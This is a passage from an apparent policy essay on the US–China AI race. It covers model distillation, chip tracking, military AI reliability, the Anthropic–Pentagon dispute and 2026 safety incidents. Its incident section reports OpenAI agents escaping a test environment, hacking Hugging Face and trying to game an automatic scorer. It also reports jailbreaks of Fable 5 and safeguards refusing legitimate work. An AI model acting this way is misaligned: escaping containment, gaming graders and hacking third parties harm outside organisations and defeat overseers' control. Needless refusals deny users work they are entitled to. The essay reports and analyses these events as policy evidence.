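Some critics reply that better security would not widen the lead much, because Chinese developers owe most of their progress to their own work. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, examined Anthropic's figures in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* on Interconnects. Assuming that each exchange produced 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (fragments of text), he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That would be enough to improve the later stages of a model's training, but he considered DeepSeek's share negligible.

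Even so, Lambert did not think distillation was crucial to the Chinese developers' abilities. The best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practicing on tasks. The model has to generate its own attempts, so another model's answers can't replace that work. Toner also thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies are so close behind, and warned against basing policy on the belief that their advances come only from theft.

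The federal agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese strategy is hard to square with those assessments. The effect of restricting access is better evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation than the number of exchanges. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Z.AI had missed the planned release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Only one unnamed person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. That same week, Z.AI released a smaller model that it says performs as well as much larger ones. The report suggests that blocking distillation can delay a Chinese developer by weeks or months, but that the company could still make progress without it.

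Security may still be important even though the critics are probably right that theft does not explain most of China's progress. No public case shows China stealing the weights of an American frontier model, so there is little evidence of how much such a theft would help. China may also be more tempted to steal a finished model if Washington closes off distillation and smuggled chips, because few other shortcuts would remain.

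### Tracking the chips

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model or use a stolen idea, so control over chips limits the damage from a leak. Smuggling weakens export controls. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Location verification would let regulators check that an exported chip is still where the buyer said it would be.

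One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between them. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in southern Malaysia and a server in nearby Singapore checks on it. If the chip were in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, its reply would take at least about 25 milliseconds. A faster reply would rule out Shanghai, but a slower one would only be a reason to investigate, since ordinary network delays can also cause it. Dorsey (2026), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, calls this one of the most promising solutions and notes that developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia chips.

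The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use a mechanism of this kind. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections should be random so that nobody can move chips before the inspectors arrive.

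The chip industry's trade group called the chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, Nvidia representatives told him the company could track its chips. In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defense act.

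CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses location verification as a way to enforce export controls. Safety advocates also see it as a way to verify agreements to limit large training runs, since every party to such an agreement has to know where the large clusters of chips are. Amodei's proposal for a deal with authoritarian governments depends on this kind of verification.

The bill would supply only part of what such a deal needs. It covers exported American chips, but not chips in American data centers or those that Huawei makes. A chip's location also doesn't reveal what it is computing or who is renting it. A chip can be in Malaysia, where it is supposed to be, and still train a model for a company in Beijing. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to address this by requiring licenses for large-scale access from China. The Business Times reported that Moonshot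 expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas compute.

### When security is worth the delay

Strong security can slow the company that adopts it, so it helps the lead only if it prevents more loss than it causes. A simple formula shows the tradeoff. Let L be the American lead in months, d the months lost to security measures, and q the chance that a rival steals enough to erase the lead. Then

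expected lead = (L − d)(1 − q)

If the United States has a six-month lead and a 30% chance of losing it to theft, its expected lead is 6 × 0.7, or 4.2 months. If security measures cut the chance of theft to 10% but slow US work by d months, the expected lead becomes (6 − d) × 0.9. That is more than 4.2 months as long as d is under about 1.3 months, or 40 days. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the actual chance of theft.

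The answer is sensitive to the assumptions, as these variations show.

| Illustrative case | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Six-month lead, chance of theft falls from 30% to 10% | 1.3 months |
| Same, but the lead is nine months | 2 months |
| Same as the first, but theft erases only half the lead | 0.6 months |
| Same as the first, but the chance of theft falls only to 25% | 0.4 months |

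The objection that secrecy slows research is a claim about d. If q is the chance of theft over one year, the first case allows security to slow research by about 11% that year. Measures at levels 1 and 2 should slow it far less. Level 3 is more demanding for a company, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it is compatible with a recognizable corporate structure.

The objection is much stronger at levels 4 and 5. A researcher who can't travel freely or discuss a problem with another team may easily lose a tenth of their productivity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting ideas to reduce productivity more than protecting weights does, because it means restricting people's daily work. They suggest that a company might reasonably guard its weights at level 4 and its ideas only at level 2. That would leave the more widely useful secrets less protected, but it would avoid much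 of the delay.

Companies have strong commercial reasons to protect models that cost them so much, and another objection is that government therefore need not get involved. But a company suffers only part of the harm from a theft. It loses sales, while the country loses part of its lead and the public faces the risk of misuse. A company that slows down for security may also fall behind an American competitor that doesn't. Commercial incentives partly work against preventing distillation, since stricter checks turn away some paying customers.

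Companies also face obstacles they can't remove themselves. Toner reports that their lawyers advise them to limit what they tell each other about distillation, for fear of breaking antitrust law. State employment laws may also discourage close vetting of staff. She recommends that the government give clearer legal guidance on both and share more of its intelligence about threats. These changes would hardly delay American developers, so even a small reduction in the chance of theft would justify them. She adds that vetting must not drive away foreign researchers, on whom American AI depends heavily.

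Security can also conflict with other safety measures. Each outside evaluator whom Amodei wants inside an AI company is another person who could leak its secrets. Toner's testimony offers a way to reduce the conflict. The public and the government mostly need to know what a model can do, what goals the developer trains it to pursue, and why the developer considers the risks acceptable. A rival trying to catch up wants the weights and the training methods, and a company can answer most of the public's questions without revealing either.

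## Reliability as an advantage in military AI

Keeping a model out of Chinese hands gives the United States a military advantage only once American forces use the model themselves. Supporters of the competitiveness argument think safety work would help those forces adopt it. Testing shows commanders how a system behaves and where it fails, so they learn when they can trust it. Units then adopt it for the tasks it does well, and the country whose forces do this sooner and more widely gains an advantage.

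The argument goes back at least to *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter in the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress. The commissioners warned that if AI often failed or behaved unpredictably, leaders would not adopt it, troops would not use it and Congress would stop paying for it. They took the term "justified confidence" from an engineering standard, which calls for stronger grounds for confidence the more people depend on a system. An operator may follow a targeting aid's mistakes if they trust it too much, or ignore its good advice if they trust it too little.

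The commissioners also admitted that the usual methods of testing military systems could not give enough assurance about AI, and that agencies had no common way to measure whether an AI system would perform as intended. They called for an entirely new type of testing.

### How small errors add up

Reliability matters more as AI systems take on longer tasks. Suppose an AI agent plans a resupply mission in n steps, such as reading a report, checking a map and drafting an order, and gets each step right with probability p. If the steps fail independently and any failure ruins the task, then

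chance of success = p^n

| Steps in the task | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% reliable per step | 99.99% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 98% |
| 500 | Under 1% | 61% | 95% |

Over 50 steps, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time fails about two times in five, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time fails about one time in 20. The difference might be hard to notice on single steps. Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a system do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

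Neither assumption holds exactly. People can often correct a mistake before it ruins the task. If a supervisor catches and fixes 90% of the errors made by the 99% system, the error rate falls to 0.1% per step, and success over 50 steps rises from 61% to 95%. Good monitoring can therefore improve reliability as much as a far better model would.

Errors also tend to share causes. Suppose a model always fails in fog and never otherwise, and 1% of missions take place in fog. Its 50-step missions succeed 99% of the time, much more often than the formula predicts, but every unit in the fog fails at once. An enemy who learned of this weakness could attack in fog.

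AI developers already have strong commercial reasons to reduce errors. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the length of tasks its models can reliably complete doubles roughly every four months. Under the formula, the error rate per step would halve every four months and fall by seven-eighths in a year. The armed forces can buy much of that improvement. Military safety work adds most where commercial customers have little experience, such as when an enemy tries to make the system fail.

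### Official policy before 2026

The Defense Department has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The updated version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote that the policy's procedures are supposed to ensure that weapons work as intended, operate only within set areas, let people stop them, and resist enemy manipulation.

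The directive also deals with commanders' trust. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the directive requires training that helps operators and commanders understand what a system can and can't do in realistic conditions, and controls that trained operators find easy to understand.

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 included both leadership and safety in its title. One of its three aims is "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence", according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policies (*National Security Memorandum on AI*).

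The Trump administration opposed most AI regulation, but it kept part of this reasoning in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called for research on interpretability (explaining why a model produces a particular output) and robustness (keeping a model working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions). The stated reason was that unpredictable models are hard to use in defense.

### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

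Hegseth put much more weight on speed in the strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. In his view, the military must accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't always do what people want.

Hegseth told officials to get the latest models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and to make this a primary criterion for buying models. A new "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly and could waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. He also told officials to eliminate "blockers" to several things, including "test and evaluation and certification". It is unclear from the wording whether he wanted faster tests or fewer tests.

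Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* somewhat overstates its objection that the Pentagon now measures success by how fast it adopts technology, not by whether the technology works. Officials must track the speed of deployment, but also how much each system is used and how it affects missions. The Pentagon's strategy also funds better simulations and calls for constant field experiments, with feedback from operators within days. These experiments are a form of testing, although operators may already depend on a system by the time they find a fault in it.

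Deploying models sooner can improve reliability when models are improving this quickly. Suppose the newest model gets 99.9% of steps right, and the Pentagon spends three months testing each model before using it. If error rates halve every four months, the model in use makes about 1.7 times as many errors as the newest one. On a 50-step task, it succeeds 92% of the time instead of 95%. The testing is then worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than the three-point drop in success rate causes, which it might not for many office tasks.

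Reliability probably matters more for weapons than for other uses, because a single failure can kill the wrong people and the average success rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are. The strategy barely distinguishes between the two. One of its seven lead projects gives AI models to three million military and civilian personnel. Another develops agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

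The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* makes a good case for speed in the first kind of work. AI can draft contracts in hours instead of weeks and predict when aircraft will need maintenance, and treating it as a technology that needs more research would delay these uses. A contract officer can correct a bad draft, but nobody can undo an attack on the wrong target, so the formula's assumption that one failure ruins everything fits the kill chain more closely.

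On June 5 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that replaced Biden's. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. But reliability is still an official requirement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that systems in use must be robust, steerable and controllable. Assurance is one of the memorandum's four parts, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

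Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reported. The deadline fell in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since.

Gallego wrote his letter a week after Trump signed the memorandum, and his objection was partly about American military power. He warned that hastily fielded weapons could kill American troops, allied soldiers or civilians in a host country. The host government might then restrict or end American use of its bases and airspace. An adversary that understood this would have a reason to trick the weapons into causing such an incident. On this view, rushing an AI weapon into use could reduce American military reach overall.

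### Whether assurance speeds or slows adoption

There is little public evidence on this question, partly because the Pentagon keeps its weapons reviews private. It has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies its autonomous weapons directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot compare how quickly units adopted tested and less tested systems.

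The 2023 revision of the directive gives some support to the idea that clear rules help. It grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide programs through the review. Experts told Breaking Defense that this turned a vague process into one officials could complete, without adding major new limits on autonomous weapons. Program managers may avoid a review that nobody understands, so a longer but clearer rule can be easier to satisfy. But the experts' view was a prediction and doesn't show what happened after the revision took effect.

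Pilots and drone operators also need practice with a system before they will rely on it. Defense News reported in July that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, thinks simulations and exercises will be key to building operators' trust in collaborative combat aircraft, drones meant to fly with crewed fighters. His view fits the theory, but it doesn't show how much trust such exercises create.

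Assurance can also be slow. The Pentagon's security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it to work on top-secret projects. The agency was checking the company's security, not Claude's reliability, but a similar wait for every new model would leave the military using AI several generations old.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported in April that the military used AI in the war but humans made the final decisions. A person who reviews each decision can make up for a less reliable model if they have time to notice its errors. The time spent checking limits how much AI can speed up the force, which is the main reason to want a model that needs less checking.

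Plans for greater autonomy are moving ahead. Two months after Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a memo set near-term deadlines for it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Chinese defense experts have similar worries. In 2024 CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare and found that these experts saw serious technical obstacles to using AI and doubted how trustworthy the systems were. If both militaries are holding back for the same reason, the first to solve the problem would gain an advantage. That advantage might not last, because researchers publish much of their work on reliability and China can use it too.

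### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A system is reliable if it does what its commander intends. A limit on use is a supplier's ban on certain purposes, however well the system would serve them. A system can have either one without the other. Safety advocates often want both, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a military customer can want reliability and reject limits.

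Anthropic and the Pentagon began on good terms, and Anthropic's reputation for caution evidently did not keep it out of military work. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* that the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Agencies used them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

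The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that neither side contested. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

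In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In his January strategy, Hegseth then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. The Pentagon could test that claim, and a better model might remove the objection. On surveillance, Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But it also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and a more reliable model would make that problem worse.

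Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called their concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions, treating it as essential to national security.

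Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk label, which he made formal in early March. The government had never applied the label to an American company before, according to the Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026).

### Limits on use as a reliability problem

The Pentagon defended the label on grounds of reliability. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found nothing in the record to support this. Claude models do not change once the Pentagon has deployed them, and Anthropic cannot access them. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before approving it for operations. The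 government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On August 27, Lin ruled that Trump and Hegseth had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI.

Hegseth had also applied the label under a second law, and on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge to that one by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that he also found the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform authorized work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and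 bar it from defense work.

The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in that case. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier who can withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

That argument is partly right. A model that stops because its maker trained it to refuse is as useless to a commander as one that stops because of a fault. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a mild form of this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts and Anthropic had to help fix it.

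But a contractual restriction alone can't shut down a model that is already running. The fear makes more sense for future models, which a supplier could train to refuse certain missions. To guard against that, the Pentagon would need tests that reveal hidden behavior. Such tests are difficult because a model can pass all of them and still act differently in a situation nobody tested. Developing them is a central aim of safety research, so the Pentagon's case against Anthropic is a reason to fund more of that research.

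Takshashila thinks this shows the risk of promoting AI safety in national security terms. Anthropic had helped build the case that frontier AI is powerful enough to need controls like those on the spread of weapons. Officials could then argue that a private company should not have the final say over something so powerful. An advocate who stresses AI's importance to the contest with China risks giving officials the same argument.

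NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, but its terms are hostile to limits set by suppliers. Crowell & Moring report that it directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy. Even so, the government has kept using Anthropic's help where it needed it. Goldstein cites a June report that half a dozen of the company's engineers were working at the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations.

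Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. The company says the ruling puts American firms at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it. Even a complete victory would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude, since Lin held that it may choose any supplier. Anthropic can't prevent a mission by refusing to take part as long as other companies will accept "any lawful use".

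## How an AI disaster at home could cost the United States its lead

The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic affected one company and its government customers, but a serious accident might lead the government to restrict every American company's models. Some security analysts warn that the United States could lose its lead as a result. An early version of this argument appears in *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The article compares AI to nuclear power, where a statistical analysis associated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide.

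### From accident to lost lead

The argument has five steps, and each depends on something that might not happen.

1. An AI system causes or assists a large disaster, such as a cyberattack, a failure of critical infrastructure or the release of an engineered germ. American safety rules can prevent it only if they cover the system responsible. They would do little about an attacker who used a Chinese open-weight model.
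2. The public loses trust in AI. People have to blame the technology in general, and not just one careless company or the criminals who misused its product. CNAS thought this likely because most Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI.
3. The government responds harshly or in haste. Its response has to slow American companies more than the rules that would have prevented the disaster.
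4. Development and adoption slow down. The restrictions have to cover most of the leading developers and last for months.
5. China gains. Chinese developers have to keep working at something close to full speed while the Americans are stuck.

An outcome that depends on several plausible steps can still be unlikely. If each of the last four steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, a disaster would lead to a Chinese gain only 24% of the time.

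CNAS's later work focuses most on preventing the third step. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS report from November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers describe risk management as "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it". They argue that if officials have practiced responding to AI incidents, a single setback need not cause a panic that could delay American AI by years. They want the government to get better at spotting new risks, changing policy quickly and containing damage. Their proposals include protection for whistleblowers, regular exercises with AI companies, and a plan for making tests and information sharing compulsory if voluntary arrangements fail.

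Both publications also warn against burdensome regulation. The full article in Just Security recommends government experts who can evaluate models, a central system for reporting incidents, and response plans agreed with industry. These measures would take developers very little time. The "Chernobyl moment" argument was therefore a case for light oversight, and using it to defend a much slower pace of development requires further premises.

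### When safety rules pay for themselves

Safety rules increase the expected lead if they save more time than they cost. Let p be the chance of a disaster in a given year and r the share of that chance that the rules remove. Let D be the months of lead that a disaster would cost, and c the months that the rules cost each year. The rules pay for themselves when

p × r × D > c

Suppose the rules would halve the risk (r = 0.5) and a disaster would set the United States back six months (D = 6). If the rules set it back 0.2 months a year, or six days, the top of the range from Alexander's estimates, p must exceed 0.2 / 3, or about 7%. If they set it back 2.5 months a year, roughly one of Amodei's proposed 60–90 day waits, p must exceed 2.5 / 3, or about 83%.

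These numbers are illustrative, and the threshold moves a good deal when they change.

| Illustrative case | Yearly risk needed if rules cost 6 days | Yearly risk needed if rules cost 2.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Rules halve the risk, disaster costs 6 months | 7% | 83% |
| Same, but disaster costs 24 months | 2% | 21% |
| Same as the first, but disaster costs 1.5 months | 27% | Rules never pay |
| Same as the first, but rules remove only a tenth of the risk | 33% | Rules never pay |

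A yearly risk of 7% adds up to about 30% over five years. Many people who worry about AI would accept an estimate that high, so the less burdensome rules pass the test on fairly ordinary assumptions. A long wait passes only if a disaster is very likely or would set the United States back by far more than its present lead.

D must be an average over every possible outcome of a disaster, including those where the chain of events stops early and the United States loses no time. If the full chain would set the United States back 12 months but happens only 24% of the time, D is about 2.9 months. The lighter rules are then worthwhile only if the yearly risk is at least about 14%.

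The proposals of Egan and colleagues mostly reduce D, the damage to the lead once something has gone wrong. Halving D reduces the expected loss as much as halving p, the chance of a disaster. If rules halved p and preparation halved D, together they would prevent three-quarters of the expected loss. Preparation also gives some protection against accidents that American rules can't prevent, such as those involving foreign models.

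Nobody has a reliable estimate of p, and the rules' supporters disagree about it. Someone as worried as Amodei might put it at 50%. With the same r and D, rules would save up to 1.5 months of lead a year, which is still less than a single 75-day wait. To defend the wait as a way to stay ahead of China, that person would have to believe that a disaster would shorten the lead by more than six months, or that Chinese developers would slow down too. The formula also leaves out deaths, injuries and destroyed property, which people who favor slowing down usually care about more than the lead.

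### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of two models, one of them an unreleased prototype, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The core of the attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

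OpenAI did not know about the breach at Hugging Face for a week. Hugging Face announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI published its own investigation on August 26, the same day as METR and Redwood Research, two research groups it had asked to examine the week from July 7 to July 13. The two groups identified 1,200 agents that had sent each other 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Forlini reports that the agents had quickly found a way to produce answers without solving the test problems as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers.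 OpenAI concluded that its monitoring had been inadequate and that some early signs could have led to a quicker response.

The damage was small. The agents reached a limited set of internal data and some credentials, which Hugging Face revoked. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan, who also worked on the November report, treated the incident as a lucky warning in CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026). Because it did so little damage, the incident is weak evidence of how Americans would react to a disaster.

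It does help estimate r, the share of the risk that rules would remove. The agents escaped during a test of dangerous abilities, so a law that only required such tests before release would not have prevented the attack, but rules about isolating and monitoring models inside the company might have. Based on tests it ran afterward, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the attack, but the agents were running without the same safeguards. Scanlon and Egan wrote that the federal government had no oversight of models that companies use only internally.

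Training seems to help as well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simulation built from the hardest tasks in the original test. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs when its normal safeguards were off. Astra, a newer model, never tried. These are OpenAI's own results, and the company designed the simulation after learning what had gone wrong, so the results may overstate how well Astra would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

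The government did not crack down after OpenAI's admission. A week later, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to push for a quick rollout of its latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). When OpenAI later decided to delay Astra, it told the administration voluntarily, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

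OpenAI slowed itself down after the incident. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release while it secured its systems. It restarted its largest planned run only on August 28, more than five weeks after it discovered what its agents had done. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra came out on September 3, first to a limited group of organizations. The release had slipped by several weeks, partly because of the incident and partly because OpenAI had found signs that Astra could break into well-protected systems on its own.

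The new monitoring may delay OpenAI more. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors, ten times what Alexander allowed for his whole list of safety rules. If monitoring added 20% to all of a company's computing, and ten times the compute were worth a six-month lead, the company would be set back by about two weeks. Alexander's conversion from compute to time gives one to two months. The real delay is smaller, because OpenAI monitors only part of its work, and it might have needed better monitoring for a model like Astra anyway.

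There is no sign that China gained ground. Other American companies kept working, and OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some releases but neither was stopping, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the American lead, but Axios had already reported this by July 17, four days before OpenAI admitted its role. By November, estimates of China's lag had risen again, though they are too rough to show a delay of two or three weeks.

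The incident could still reduce the United States' lead in another way. Amodei cited it as one of his two reasons for slowing AI development, and described it as a danger to the whole industry even though nobody was hurt. If Congress adopted his waiting period, an attack that did little damage would have helped cause a delay of months, with the pressure coming from the head of an AI company rather than a frightened public.

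One Chinese developer, Z.AI, did get some useful publicity. When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it first tried American models, but their safeguards blocked the malicious code it needed to analyze. It instead used Z.AI's open-weight model, GLM-5.2. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) argues that a ban on Chinese models would have left an American company less able to defend itself. The example also suggests that the break-even condition is incomplete, because safeguards that refuse legitimate work make a model less useful even if they never delay its release.

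### The June shutdown order

A month earlier, the government had reacted much more strongly to a much smaller problem. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected organizations could use, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed their findings to the Treasury secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

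The Commerce Department acted within about a day. In a letter on June 12, it told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

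The department let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If so, the order kept customers from using an American model for something a Chinese model could already do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and the government's technical case was still unclear when Rasser wrote in late July.

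The order supports the third step of CNAS's argument, that officials may respond hastily. An administration that opposed AI regulation took two of the most capable American models off the market with almost no warning. It relied on export law, and Rasser notes that lawyers have not settled whether that law applies when a foreigner uses a model running on American servers. He blames the lack of a standard process for judging such risks and choosing a proportionate remedy, and he wants Congress to create an agency to do this.

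But officials reached the third step without a disaster or a public turn against the models. Safety rules probably wouldn't have prevented the order, either. Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers for thousands of hours on attempts to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. The company thinks perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer, and it warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. This kind of disruption calls for better government procedures, which is closer to what Egan and colleagues proposed than to what most safety bills contain.

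Generalizing from this case is also risky, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor. Officials might have responded more calmly to the same report about another company.

The direct effect on American AI was small. Eighteen days is about a tenth of a six-month lead, and only Anthropic lost that time. Its older models stayed available, and its American competitors kept working. The order may have slowed some research inside Anthropic, since it also barred the company's foreign employees from using the new models. A shutdown would erase a six-month lead only if it lasted about ten times as long and covered every leading American developer. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January, so a stoppage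 of that length would let the open-weight models catch up.

Chinese companies gained users at the time, though the order was probably not the main reason. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*, a republished Nikkei Asia report, uses data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch among hundreds of models. Chinese models handled 25 trillion tokens there in the last week of June, more than twice as many as at the end of May and 78% more than American models.

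Chinese models had already overtaken American ones in usage several times since February. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reported that they held the top four places in the week of the order, which came only on the Friday evening. They were also far cheaper. A million output tokens cost $50 from Fable 5 and $4.40 from GLM-5.2, according to Fortune (2026). At one point in mid-July, two weeks after Fable 5 came back, the five most-used models were all Chinese. Customers who had left because of the order may have stayed away, which would matter more for American exports than for the lead in models, but the price difference would explain the same pattern.

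Z.AI's shares rose by about a third on the Monday after the order, though the company had also just released GLM-5.2, which gave investors another reason to buy. According to *Investor and Informant*, the shutdown also hurt Chinese developers, because they could no longer copy the outputs of Claude's most capable generation. Both effects would have mattered more if the shutdown had lasted longer.

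### Harm to both countries

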